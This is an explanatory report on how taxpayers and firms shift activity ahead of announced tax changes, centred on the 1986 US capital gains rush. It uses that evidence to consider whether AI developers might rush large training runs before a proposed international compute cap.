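# How far people and firms move activity ahead of announced tax changes, and what that suggests about AI training before a compute cap

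## What anticipatory shifting is and why it matters for a compute cap

Anticipatory shifting means doing something earlier or later than planned because of an expected rule change. For example, the top US federal tax rate on long-term capital gains rose from 20% to 28% at the start of 1987. A shareholder with a $100,000 long-term gain would owe at most $20,000 in federal tax on a sale in December 1986, but could owe $28,000 if they waited until January.

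Economists call such a sale a realization because it turns a paper gain into taxable income. Many shareholders sold in December. The U.S. Treasury's *Taxes Paid on Capital Gains for Returns with Positive Net Capital Gains* (2016) shows that realized gains nearly doubled in 1986 and then fell by more than half in 1987.

The window is the time between when people expect or hear of a change and when it takes effect. If the shareholder would have sold in January anyway, the December sale is retiming, which changes the date of a sale but not the amount sold in the long run. January sales are then lower because some of them already happened in December, and this shortfall is the reversal.

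British officials call the early kind of shifting "forestalling". The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, also uses "locking in" for holding on to an asset in the hope of better terms later. One law can lead people to bring some activity forward and delay other activity. The American act that raised the tax on gains also cut the top corporate rate from 46% to 34%, and firms responded by delaying revenue and bringing expenses forward, according to research reviewed in *Fiscal Foresight and Information Flows* (Leeper, Walker and Yang, 2009).

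### From rumour to aftermath

A typical case begins with rumour, when people suspect a change that no government has yet promised. It then moves through announcement, enactment into law, and the effective date, when the change starts to bind. Any reversal appears in the aftermath. Leeper and colleagues divide the wait into a legislative lag, from proposal to law, and an implementation lag, from law to effect. Estimates of the combined lag range from a couple of months to two years or more.

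The 1986 tax reform shows how hard it can be to say when a window opened. The House of Representatives passed its bill on 17 December 1985. Two weeks later, the overnight interest rate between American banks jumped by almost 4.5 percentage points as traders rearranged their holdings in case the new rules applied from the start of 1986. The bill did not become law until 22 October 1986, and it took effect ten weeks later, on 1 January 1987. But Steigerwald and Stuart, whose work Leeper and colleagues cite, inferred from investment data that firms had 16.5 months' foresight of this reform, compared with 4.5 months for the tax changes of 1954, 1962 and 1981. Counting from enactment rather than from when people first seriously expected the reform therefore makes the window shorter and the response look faster.

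Bond prices can help date the rumour stage. *Quantitative Effects of Fiscal Foresight* (Leeper, Richter and Walker, 2010) uses American municipal bonds, whose interest is exempt from federal tax. If an ordinary bond yields 10% and a comparable municipal bond yields 7%, an investor facing a 30% tax rate earns the same after tax from either, so the prices imply an expected rate of about 30%. When that implied rate rises before any law has passed, investors expect a tax rise. The method needs bonds that match in risk and maturity, which is hard to achieve. The paper found that long foresight was rare and clustered around wars and major changes to the tax code. The famous cases of anticipatory shifting come disproportionately from those episodes, so they may not be typical of tax changes in general.

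A government can also leave no time between announcing a tax increase and applying it. In October 2024 Britain raised its main capital gains tax rates on the day of the Budget, so people could not sell at the old rates after the announcement. It phased in the increase to the reduced rate for people selling their own businesses, which the Office for Budget Responsibility saw as an incentive to sell early. Even for the main rates, the Office's forecast assumed that some people had sold before Budget day because they expected an increase.

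### Which responses are largest

Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan, has long argued that taxes affect some kinds of behaviour much more than others. In *Tax Systems*, Slemrod (2002) describes a "clear hierarchy" in which the timing of transactions responds most, followed by accounting and financial arrangements, such as relabelling income or moving it from a company's tax return to its owner's. Decisions about how much to work, save and invest respond least.

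People make the easiest adjustments first and on a large scale. Kopczuk (2025) sets this out formally in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*. A taxpayer keeps reducing taxable income until removing one more dollar costs as much as the tax it saves. At a 28% rate, removing that dollar is worth up to 28 cents of expense or inconvenience. Selling shares a few weeks early usually costs far less than the tax at stake, so people can move a great deal of selling before the cost of moving more equals the tax saved, whereas the cost of changing a career or a factory's output rises quickly.

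The evidence for the ordering comes mainly from what happened after two American laws. A 1981 law cut the top income tax rate from 70% to 50%, and a 1986 law cut it to 28% by 1988. The evidence on timing extends well beyond capital gains. Researchers found that executives timed when they exercised their stock options around tax changes, and that taxes affected when people married and when children were born. Even dates of death shifted slightly around changes in the estate tax, though Slemrod acknowledges that some of the shift may be in the dates families reported rather than in when people died.

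Responses in the middle of the ordering are the easiest to misread. The rich reported far more personal income after 1986, but much of the increase was probably corporate income reclassified as personal, rather than proof that lower rates had made them work harder. *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s* (Slemrod 1996) examines where the income came from. The top personal rate had fallen below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began, so owners had reason to convert their firms into S-corporations, whose profits count as the owners' personal income. Some 375,000 companies filed for that status in the first half of 1987, against about 150,000 in a typical half-year before. Martin Feldstein's influential estimate of a large response relied on only 57 taxpayers in its top group, and one of them accounted for nearly half of the growth in partnership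 and S-corporation income.

Pay rose much less than business income. Auten and Carroll, using a bigger sample that followed the same taxpayers, found that the real wages and salaries of the highest-income group rose 4.9% between 1985 and 1989, while their S-corporation income rose 161.8%. How much people work is at the bottom of the ordering, but it did respond in some cases. Eissa found that married women whose tax rates fell sharply worked more.

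The ranking is drawn from two reforms in one country, so it should be treated with some caution. Small measured changes in work and saving might mean that people do not much care about the tax, but Slemrod (1992), in *Do Taxes Matter?*, points out that they might also reflect the many other ways a tax system gives people to respond. If the easy ways to avoid tax were removed, the real response could grow. Don Fullerton, commenting on the 1996 chapter, objected that the 1986 act changed the structure of taxation as well as its rates, so one should not attribute everything that followed to the rates. Both points make the lower part of the ranking less secure. Neither weakens the top much, because a surge in sales just before a known deadline, followed by a slump just after, is hard to explain except as a change in timing.

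The ordering also ranks kinds of response, not kinds of activity. Buying a machine is real investment, but a firm that buys the same machine in December instead of March has changed only the timing. Moving that purchase still takes more effort than moving a share sale.

### What sets the size of a shift, and how to measure it

How much activity moves depends on the reward for acting early, the amount of activity that people can move, and the time they have to move it. For shareholders in 1986, the reward was up to eight cents on each dollar of gain. They could also realize years of accumulated gains at once, whereas a nurse could not work her 1987 shifts in December 1986. A broker can sell shares in an afternoon, but a developer cannot plan and build an office block in ten weeks. If any one of the three is small, the shift will be small. For example, people cannot act early, however large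 the reward, if a new rule takes effect on the day it is announced.

To compare shifts in share sales, salaries and buildings, this report uses months of normal activity moved. This is the excess activity between a tax change's announcement and its start date, divided by the usual monthly amount. Suppose a car dealer normally sells 100 cars a month, and on 1 October the government announces a new car tax starting on 1 January. The dealer sells 110 cars in October, 140 in November and 250 in December. That makes 500 cars instead of the usual 300, so the excess is 200 cars, or two months of normal activity.

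Sales after the deadline show how much of the excess was retimed and how much was additional. If the dealer sells only 100 cars between January and March, the shortfall is also 200, and the whole surge looks like retiming. If the shortfall is 150, perhaps 50 of the early buyers would never have bought a car otherwise. Real cases are harder to measure because the tax itself may permanently cut normal sales to, say, 90 a month, and a recession or a popular new model may also change sales during the period. Researchers therefore need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the announced change, and the measure is only as accurate as that estimate. The measure also ignores speed, so it treats two months of activity moved within a fortnight the same as two months moved within a year.

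### Training compute and the proposed caps

An AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the output improves, and each adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at best. A thousand H100s working at 40% of that speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month. They would need about 80 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while a hundred thousand H100s at the same speed would need between nine and ten months.

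A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify a level for the cap. One is the proposal by Scher and colleagues, described below. The others are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

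| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no level given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand. This matters for any rush to train before a cap, because only runs above the cap would need to happen before it takes effect. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. A cap at 10^24 would have forbidden both, while a cap at 10^27 would have allowed runs two hundred times as large.

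Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the lowest limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published in November 2025. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear. They focus more on training than on inference (running a finished model) because once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to police its use, which takes far more intrusive controls.

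That choice rewards acting early, because a cap on new training leaves existing models in service. A developer that finishes a large run before the effective date keeps the result, much as the shareholder who sold in December kept the 20% rate. The run has to be finished by then, because the draft treaty wording in *Article IV*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the dangers of superintelligence, requires a state that discovers a run above the limit to halt it. The same article bans post-training, the further training of an already trained model, above 10^23 FLOP, so a developer could not count on rushing the first phase and doing a large second phase later.

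Such a cap would also probably not arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. That may be the only politically feasible route, but it would give every developer long and clear notice. A rush to train models shortly before the cap took effect could produce some of the very models it is meant to prevent.

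If governments announce a cap months ahead, how much training would developers rush through before it starts? They could not use every chip for this, since they also need chips to serve users and run experiments. No cap of this kind has ever taken effect, so some of the best evidence available is how taxpayers behave before an announced tax change takes effect.

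## When acting early pays: the arithmetic

A shareholder who sells before a tax rise pays a lower rate but pays the tax sooner, and so loses the return that money could have earned. Selling early therefore makes sense only for someone who would have sold fairly soon anyway. How soon depends on the two tax rates and on how fast the investment grows.

### The break-even formula

Suppose an investor owns shares that have risen in value and has not yet paid tax on the gain. The tax rate on gains is t0 now and will rise to t1 in January. The investor plans to sell later, when each dollar invested will have grown to R dollars. At 7% a year, for example, R is 1.07 after one year and about 1.23 after three.

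An investor who sells now pays t0 on the gain, puts what is left into similar shares, and eventually pays t1 on their growth. An investor who waits pays t1 on the whole gain at the end. For each dollar of existing gain, selling now saves t1 − t0 in tax. But it also takes t0 out of the investment early. That money would have grown by t0(R − 1), and the investor would have kept a share 1 − t1 of the growth after tax. Selling now therefore wins if:

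t1 − t0 > t0(R − 1)(1 − t1)

Solving for R gives the break-even formula:

R < t1(1 − t0) / [t0(1 − t1)]

The break-even point does not depend on the original purchase price. A lower purchase price means a bigger gain, but the tax saved and the growth lost both rise in proportion to that gain.

For the American rise from 20% to 28%, the right-hand side is (0.28 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.72), or 1.56. At 7% a year, an investment takes about 6.5 years to grow by that factor, so anyone who planned to sell within that time gained by selling before the rise.

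An investor holds shares that cost $50,000 and are now worth $150,000. Selling at the 20% rate means paying $20,000 in tax, which leaves $130,000 to reinvest. If the investor sells the new investment three years later, they end up with about $151,100 after all taxes, compared with $146,300 if they had held the original shares until then. Over ten years, though, selling early leaves them about $5,900 worse off.

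| Tax rate now and later | Break-even R | Years at 4% growth | Years at 7% | Years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 28% | 1.56 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 15% to 23.8% | 1.77 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 20% to 37% | 2.35 | 21.8 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

The middle row is the 2013 US increase, when the top rate on gains rose from 15% to 20% and a new 3.8% tax on investment income was added. The last row matches an example in the UNC Tax Center's *Should you sell stock before President Biden raises the capital gains tax*, in which an investor holds shares that she bought for $150,000 and that are now worth $200,000. If she sells at 20%, reinvests at 10% a year and sells again after ten years at 37%, she ends up with $380,771. If she keeps the original shares for those ten years and then sells at 37%, she ends up with $382,312. The difference is small because ten years is just past the nine-year limit in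 the table. At 20% growth the limit falls to less than five years, and waiting the full ten leaves her with over $24,000 more than selling early.

The break-even time is therefore quite sensitive to a growth rate that nobody knows in advance. Even the smallest figure in the table is more than four years, so people who would have sold within a year or two had a clear reason to act early in all three cases. The break-even time grows without limit as t1 approaches 100%, with a ban as the extreme case.

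### When the rise is only likely

Investors often have to decide before they know whether a tax rise will pass. An investor who cares only about the average outcome can still use the formula, with the expected tax rate in place of t1, because the final wealth from either choice is linear in the future rate.

If the rate is equally likely to rise from 20% to 28% or stay at 20%, the expected rate is 24%. The break-even R is then 1.26, or about 3.5 years of growth at 7%. Even with a one-in-four chance of the rise, the break-even period is about 1.8 years. So a rumour can be reason enough for someone who planned to sell next year to sell now.

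Kamin and Oh (2019) work through a similar case in *The Effects of Capital Gains Rate Uncertainty on Realization*. An investor has an asset that cost $25 and is now worth $100, and must sell it this year or next. All investments grow at 5%, and next year's tax rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 15% and 28%, so the expected rate is 21.5%. The investor should sell now if this year's rate is 20% or lower and hold if it is 21% or higher. The break-even formula puts the dividing line at 20.7%. If this year's rate is 28%, the incentive to wait is strong enough that another investment would have to return 9.2 percentage points more than the current one to justify switching now.

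Kamin and Oh acknowledge that this example exaggerates how much expected rate changes matter, because the investor has only a one-year horizon and a rate change is very likely. The actual US rate stayed the same in 71% of years between 1980 and 2018.

The formula also treats the sale as a one-time decision made today. But an investor can often wait to see whether the bill passes and still sell before it takes effect. Shaviro (2019), in *NYU Tax Policy Colloquium, week 3*, a response to Kamin and Oh's paper, distinguishes uncertainty, which a cautious investor dislikes, from the option to choose when to sell, which never has negative value. Shaviro expects uncertainty about rates to encourage people to delay selling in most cases, because they can wait for a better rate.

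*To Realize, or Not to Realize* (2020), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares an investor who knows that the rate will rise from 30% to 50% with one who faces equal chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The expected rate is the same, but the second investor should sell more now over most horizons, because paying tax today removes a risk. The conclusions differ because Elm Wealth's investor has a fixed date for the later sale and, unlike Shaviro's, cannot respond to news about the rate.

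For listed shares, Shaviro's assumption is the more realistic one in the months before a possible tax rise. Shares sell so quickly that their owners have little reason to act on a rumour if the law will come with a few weeks' notice. The owner of a business or a building may need months to find a buyer, and so cannot wait as long.

In 2010, selling before an expected tax rise was a reasonable bet, but it was better to wait until late December before making it. The American capital gains rate was due to rise from 15% to 20% at the start of 2011, and CBS News' *Capital Gains Tax Increase* said the rise appeared "a near certainty". Congress then extended the lower rate to the end of 2012. Someone who sold in December 2010, and would otherwise have sold in December 2012, paid the same rate two years earlier than necessary. At 7% growth, paying early cost them about $1,850 on a $100,000 gain.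 Had the rise gone ahead, the same sale would have left them about $3,260 better off.

### Bringing forward income

People who control a company can often choose when to pay themselves a dividend or a bonus. When Britain raised its top income tax rate from 40% to 50%, £100 of income in the top band left £60 after tax if it was paid before the change and £50 if it was paid after. Taking the income early gave the recipient 20% more to spend.

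The break-even formula for gains does not apply here, because the tax falls on the whole payment, not just its growth. Shaviro sets out the relevant algebra for a multinational deciding when to bring home foreign profits. Suppose money earns the same after-tax return inside the company and outside it. If the owner takes £100 now, the £60 left after tax grows at that return. If the owner leaves the £100 in the company, all of it grows at that return, but the owner keeps only half after taking it out later. After any number of years, the first choice is worth £60 for every £50 from the second, so there is no break-even time and taking the money at the lower rate is always better.

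The advantage of paying early runs out only if money grows faster inside the company than outside. If it earns 5% a year inside and nothing outside, the 20% advantage lasts about 3.7 years, because £50 growing at 5% takes that long to reach £60. If it earns 5% inside and 2.5% outside, the advantage lasts about 7.6 years. Such gaps can arise because the owner pays personal tax on income from savings, or because the company has to borrow for the early payment at a higher interest rate than the owner can earn.

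The shareholder faces a limit even when returns are equal, because gains on the new shares bought after a sale will also be taxed. Putting off the sale therefore has a value that putting off a dividend does not. On this arithmetic, an owner who can pay out income early has a reason to do so over a longer horizon than most shareholders have for selling early.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission, at least in the United States, is that nobody pays income tax on a gain if the investor holds the asset until death, because the heirs count only the growth after that date. Britain has a similar rule, and the Office for Budget Responsibility lists it among the reasons people delay a sale. The tax rise therefore gives no reason to sell early to anyone who firmly intends to leave their shares to their children.

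For others, the chance of dying before the planned sale lowers the expected future rate. Suppose the rate is about to rise from 20% to 28% and the investor has a two-in-seven chance of dying first. The expected future rate is then 20%, the same as the current rate, so selling early does not pay at any horizon. This matters because older people own a large share of untaxed gains. Giving shares to charity also avoids the tax, as the UNC Tax Center points out, so the expected rate is also lower on shares the owner already meant to give away.

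Trading costs make the purchase price relevant again, because an investor pays tax only on the gain but a broker or estate agent charges for the whole sale. If shares worth $100,000 include a gain of $10,000, selling before a tax rise from 20% to 28% saves at most $800. If selling and buying back costs 1%, or $1,000, the investor loses money by acting early. With a gain of $90,000, the saving is up to $7,200 and the same $1,000 matters much less. Early sellers are therefore likely to favour assets that have risen a lot and are cheap to trade. Someone who already planned to sell for good next year can ignore most of these costs, because they would have paid them anyway.

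Price risk has a similar effect. Elm Wealth notes that an investor who pays tax early may regret it if the price then falls below what they originally paid, because they would have owed nothing by waiting. They may also regret it if the price soars, because paying the tax left them with less money invested. The firm models an investor with a 20-year horizon, a rise in the tax rate from 30% to 50%, and shares with an expected return of 6%. The break-even formula gives about 14.5 years at that return, so by that measure this investor should wait. Elm Wealth reaches the same conclusion if untaxed gains make up 35% of the portfolio. If they make up 70%, it finds that selling about half before the rise is best, a result the formula cannot give because it never recommends selling only part.

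A shortage of cash can keep people from realizing a gain, or lead them to sell whatever the tax rate. A shareholder can pay the tax out of the sale, but a family that wants to keep control of its firm may have no easy way to realize the gain and still raise the money for the tax. With perfect markets and no trading costs, investors could avoid the tax entirely, for example by borrowing against their shares instead of selling them. Burman and Randolph (1994), in *Measuring Permanent Responses to Capital Gains Tax Changes in Panel Data*, note that Americans nevertheless reported between $100 billion and $200 billion of taxable gains in a typical year. Many of them must have been unable or unwilling to use such strategies.

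Some investors are also inattentive. Many Americans sell shares at a profit only weeks or even days before the one-year mark, after which a lower tax rate would apply. Others have learned to always defer tax, and do so even when a higher rate is coming. The formula assumes an alert investor who can sell cheaply and easily, so most of these reasons should make actual early selling lower than it predicts.

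### Temporary and permanent rates

Announcing a tax rise gives investors a reason to sell before it takes effect, even though today's rate stays the same. The top American rate on capital gains had been 20% since 1981, and investors could treat it as normal. Once the 1986 reform had passed, they knew the rate would soon rise. *Tax Reform and Realizations of Capital Gains in 1986* (Burman, Clausing and O'Hare, 1994) models the 20% rate in the last months of 1986 as temporary, predicts how taxpayers should respond, and tests the predictions on tax records of individual asset sales. Taxpayers responded strongly, and broadly as the theory predicted.

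A temporary discount lowers the tax on selling now but not on selling later. A permanent cut lowers both, so it gives people much less reason to prefer one date over another. Under a permanent rate, whether 20% or 28%, t0 and t1 in the break-even formula are equal. Selling early then pays only if R is below 1, which rules out any investment that grows.

An upcoming rate rise also creates a much larger incentive to time a sale than a permanently higher rate does. With 7% growth, putting off a sale for a year is worth about 1.1 cents per dollar of gain at a permanent rate of 20% and about 1.4 cents at 28%, so the higher rate adds only 0.3 cents to the reward for waiting. If the rate is about to rise from 20% to 28%, selling just before the rise instead of a year later is worth 7 cents.

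Hines and Schaffa (2023), in *Capital Gains Realizations*, extend this reasoning with a model in which tax rates never change and investors know their returns. In this model, a higher rate does not reliably make people hold assets for longer, and it can make them sell sooner because it reduces what they earn by staying invested. Since most studies find that people sell less when rates are high, Hines and Schaffa conclude that investors are probably waiting for a lower rate, including the zero rate at death. In the published version (2024), they say only that such expectations may be part of the explanation.

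Measuring the two responses separately is hard, because a tax return shows only the rate someone faced that year. Burman and Randolph used the returns of about 11,000 American taxpayers from 1979 to 1983. To estimate the permanent response, they compared people in states with higher and lower top tax rates, since those differences tend to last. To estimate the temporary response, they used years in which a person's own rate was unusually high or low, perhaps because a business had made a loss. They found that a 1% cut in the tax rate raised realized gains by 0.18% if it was permanent and by 6.42% if it was temporary. (These elasticities refer to changes in the tax rate itself, not in the share that the taxpayer keeps.)

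The permanent figure is very imprecise, and both zero and 1% are consistent with the data. *Capital Gains Realizations of the Rich and Sophisticated* (Auerbach and Siegel, 2000) repeated the exercise with a larger sample from 1986 to 1993 and found a permanent response of 0.34% and a temporary response of 4.9%. Among taxpayers with more than $10 million, almost the whole response was temporary. But when Auerbach and Siegel used the next year's tax rate as a proxy for the rate people expected in the long run, the permanent response for the full sample rose to 1.73%, and they did not know which method was better. A later study by congressional staff, reported in Tax Notes' *JCT, CBO Find Passthrough Capital Gains Are Sensitive to Tax Changes*, found a much narrower gap, with a response of 0.79% to permanent changes and 1.2% to temporary ones.

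These studies agree that temporary changes have a larger effect than permanent ones but disagree widely on how much larger. Apart from the statistics, one reason to expect a small permanent response is that people cannot keep cashing in more gains each year than their assets produce. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026) calculates from this limit that the permanent figure can be no higher than about 0.29% to 0.45%. The limit doesn't apply to a single rush before a deadline, which can draw on past years' gains.

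## Capital gains sold before the 1987 rate rise

The best-studied rush of this kind came at the end of 1986. Under the old American law, investors who had held an asset for more than six months could exclude 60% of the gain from their taxable income. The top income tax rate was 50%, so they paid at most 20% of the gain (half of the remaining 40%). The Tax Reform Act of 1986 abolished this exclusion and cut income tax rates, but not by enough to make up the difference, so the top rate on long-term gains rose to 28%.

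For most sellers, the tax rate rose proportionally more than the top rate did. Lindsey (1987), in *Capital Gains Taxes Under the Tax Reform Act of 1986*, calculated that the average tax on an extra dollar of gain would rise from about 9 cents to 21 cents. The rate would roughly triple for people with incomes under $30,000 and rise by about 75% for those with incomes over $200,000.

Investors had plenty of notice. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a common text in August 1986, eight months after the House vote. Congress passed it at the end of September, and President Reagan signed it on 22 October. Investors who waited until the final vote still had three months to sell at the old rate.

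### How much selling moved

U.S. Treasury figures put realized capital gains at $172.0 billion in 1985, $327.7 billion in 1986 and $148.4 billion in 1987. Any estimate of how many months of normal gains people moved into 1986 depends on what gains would have been that year without the Tax Reform Act, and several assumptions are reasonable.

| Assumption about a normal 1986 | Normal gains | Excess | Months of normal activity moved |
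|---|---|---|---|
| Same as 1985 | $172 billion | $156 billion | 10.9 |
| Same share of GDP as in 1985 | $182 billion | $146 billion | 9.6 |
| Growth at the 1980–85 average of 18% a year | $204 billion | $124 billion | 7.3 |
| Growth in line with share prices | $218 billion | $110 billion | 6.0 |

The last row uses figures from *Capital Gains Taxation in the United States* (Auerbach, 1988), which imply that the S&P 500 index of large American companies was about 27% higher in 1986 than in 1985. The first row is probably too high, because gains had grown every year since 1980. The last may be too low, because shares made up less than 40% of the assets people sold and the prices of other assets did not rise as fast. Seven to ten months seems a fair estimate. All four rows count the excess for the whole year, including any sales made before the bill looked certain to pass.

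The reversal is harder to measure because it depends on what gains would otherwise have been. If they would have stayed at their 1985 level, the shortfall in 1987 was $24 billion, or 1.6 months of expected gains. If they would have kept growing at 18% a year, it was $92 billion, or 4.6 months. On either assumption, the 1987 shortfall was smaller than the surge. Gains rose slightly to $163 billion in 1988, fell to $112 billion in 1991, and did not pass their 1985 level again until 1995.

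If people had brought forward sales from several future years, which the break-even formula shows could be profitable, one would expect a long, shallow slump. Gains from 1986 to 1991 averaged $171 billion a year, almost exactly the 1985 figure. But the economy grew over those years, while the higher tax rate, the stock market crash of October 1987 and the recession of 1990–91 all held gains down, so one cannot infer the size of the reversal from the totals.

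### Who sold, and when

Researchers needed records of individual sales to find out who was selling and in which months. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a suitable panel, which began with 12,980 tax returns from 1985, chosen to include many people with high incomes. The IRS followed the same taxpayers in later years and recorded what they sold.

Burman and colleagues used this panel to test their model of how people respond to a temporarily low rate. Their best-known result, which Burman and Randolph cite, is that long-term gains on company shares in December 1986 were nearly seven times those of December 1985. Burman and Randolph give this figure for shares only, though the Congressional Research Service repeats it as if it covered all capital gains.

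If December 1985 was a typical month, December 1986 contained about six extra months of gains on shares. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because investors usually wait until the new year to sell shares that have risen, which delays the tax and probably left gains in December 1985 a little below normal.

*How Sales of Capital Assets Were Affected by the Tax Reform Act*, by the IRS researchers Longton, Sailer and Wilson, reports Burman and colleagues' finding that share sales rose and fell during 1986 as Congress debated the increase. The main surge came in December, more than a month after the president signed the bill. Once the date of the increase was certain, investors had no tax reason to sell before December, because sales in October and December faced the same 20% rate.

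Longton and colleagues also used the panel to see whether the rush brought in new sellers. The number of sellers was about 7.6 million in both 1985 and 1986, but they made 41% more sales in 1986, and the average gain per sale rose by 14%. About 3.1 million of the 1986 sellers had sold nothing in 1985, and they accounted for almost a third of the gains. A similar number had sold in 1985 but sold nothing in 1986.

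In 1987 the same group of taxpayers sold $748 billion of assets, slightly more than the $734 billion of the year before, but their gains fell from $308 billion to $174 billion. That was a fall from 42 cents of gain per dollar of sales to 23 cents. Investors had already sold many of the assets with the largest gains and had more reason to keep the rest. The stock market crash that year also shrank gains and added to losses, so the new law does not explain the whole drop.

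### Which shares people sold

Bolster, Lindsey and Mitrusi (1988), in *Tax Induced Trading*, studied the rush through trading volume instead of tax returns. Their sample for 1986 covered 1,578 companies on the New York and American stock exchanges. They predicted each company's December volume from its usual relationship with total market volume, and measured how far the actual volume differed from the prediction. They then sorted the companies into five groups by how much their share prices had changed over the previous 23 months.

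In an ordinary December, investors sell stocks that have fallen, to claim the loss against that year's tax, and keep those that have risen. From 1980 to 1985, December trading volume was 24% above the predicted level for the worst-performing group of stocks and 9% below it for the best-performing group. In December 1986, volume was 26% above the predicted level for the worst performers, about the same as before, but 2% above it for the best performers. Relative to the predicted level, volume rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in each of the three better-performing groups, more than chance would easily explain.

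The researchers had also expected people to keep their losing investments, because a loss would save more tax at 1987's higher rates, but this did not happen. One possible reason is that American taxpayers could deduct only $3,000 of net losses a year from their other income and had to carry the rest forward, so someone with large losses in 1986 would use many of them at the 1987 rates anyway.

In December 1986, investors also stopped following their usual pattern of holding shares that had recently risen and selling those that had recently fallen. The old law had given them a strong reason to hold a winner for six months, after which the lower long-term rate applied, but the act removed most of that advantage. The published version, *Tax-Induced Trading* (1989), adds data for January 1987 and finds that trading in long-term winners was unusual in that month too.

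The increase of 12 percentage points in volume is much smaller than the sevenfold rise in gains, but the two are not directly comparable. Volume includes trades by pension funds and other investors that pay no tax on gains, and the method removes any increase that was common to the whole market. Trading may well have risen across the market. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a record 244.7 million shares changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 December, although futures and options also expired that day, which usually raises volume.

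The newspaper judged that selling for tax reasons had not hurt the market much, and the S&P 500 finished the year up 14.6%. If the rush had pushed prices down sharply, sellers would have lost part of their tax savings, and fewer would have gained by selling.

### Shares, buildings and private businesses

Shares are much quicker to sell than buildings or private businesses, so share sales should rise more. The IRS panel shows the value of sales for each type of asset, but not the gains. The last column below compares the increase in 1986 with average monthly sales in 1985.

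| Type of asset | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | Extra sales in 1986, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $174.3 billion | $331.7 billion | $291.5 billion | 10.8 |
| Mutual funds | $16.6 billion | $40.1 billion | $41.3 billion | 17.0 |
| Rental property | $38.4 billion | $53.5 billion | $45.3 billion | 4.7 |
| Business property | $28.8 billion | $21.7 billion | $21.4 billion | −3.0 |
| Partnerships and S-corporations | $19.2 billion | $45.2 billion | $28.8 billion | 16.3 |

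Shares and property fit the expectation that people bring forward more sales of assets that are easier to sell. In 1986, sales of shares rose by 90% and sales of rental property by 39%, while sales of business property fell. Mutual funds are as easy to sell as shares, but their sales stayed just as high in 1987, so much of their 1986 increase was probably growth rather than sales made early to avoid the higher rate.

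Sales of stakes in partnerships and S-corporations more than doubled, even though stakes in private businesses are often slow to sell. Longton and colleagues point to another part of the 1986 act, which restricted deductions for losses on paper. Many people had joined partnerships or bought rental property to generate such losses and deduct them from their other income, so the restriction gave them a second reason to sell. The figures for partnerships, and probably those for rental property, therefore overstate the response to the higher tax on gains.

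Older evidence also suggests that investors respond to tax rates more when selling shares than when selling real estate. Gravelle (1987), of the Congressional Research Service, cites a Treasury study of tax returns from the early 1970s. The study estimated that a 1% increase in the tax rate reduced reported gains on shares by 2.07% and on real estate by 0.71%.

### The dispute over revenue

Economists were already arguing about whether a higher tax on capital gains raises any money. If the rate rises by 10% and taxable gains fall by more than about 10%, the government collects less. The rush to sell in 1986 made the argument harder to settle, because it showed how strongly people respond to a tax change they can see coming.

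Lindsey's April 1987 paper converted the results of five earlier studies to the same form. In the study with the smallest response, by Joseph Minarik, gains rose by 2.55% for every 1% increase in the share of a gain that the seller keeps after tax. In the study with the largest, by Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, they rose by 10.5%. Lindsey applied these responses to a large sample of actual tax returns and ran 13 simulations of the new law. In 12 of them, the law lost revenue over five years, and in the other, revenue was almost unchanged. The Treasury forecast that the law would raise revenue by about $22 billion.

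Gravelle replied in June that most of these studies had probably mistaken timing for a lasting response. Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki had used tax returns from 1973 alone. Suppose a shopkeeper has a bad year, drops into a lower tax bracket and sells some shares while the rate is low. In data for one year, the shopkeeper looks like someone who always faces a low rate and always sells a lot. A researcher who compares such people with those on higher rates will conclude that a permanent tax cut would lead everyone to sell far more.

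Later studies tried to solve this by averaging each person's tax rate over three years. But a dip that lasts one year still lowers the average by a third of its size, and some dips last longer. Gravelle also pointed out that a low tax rate and a large sale can have a common cause. A big medical bill, for example, may force someone to sell shares and give them a deduction that lowers their tax rate. Studies that compared national totals from year to year had found smaller responses, and Lindsey had left several of them out. Gravelle concluded that cutting the tax would probably lose revenue, particularly in the long run.

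The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar view using national data for 1954 to 1985. Its report, *How Capital Gains Tax Rates Affect Revenues* (Toder and Ozanne, 1988), estimated that each percentage point added to the tax rate reduces gains by 3.1% to 3.9%. On that basis, the 1986 act would raise between $2.6 billion and $5.9 billion a year, compared with $22.4 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. However, the reduction could plausibly be as low as 0.5% or as high as 5.9% per point. At the upper end, revenue would peak at a tax rate of only 17%, so the act would lose money.

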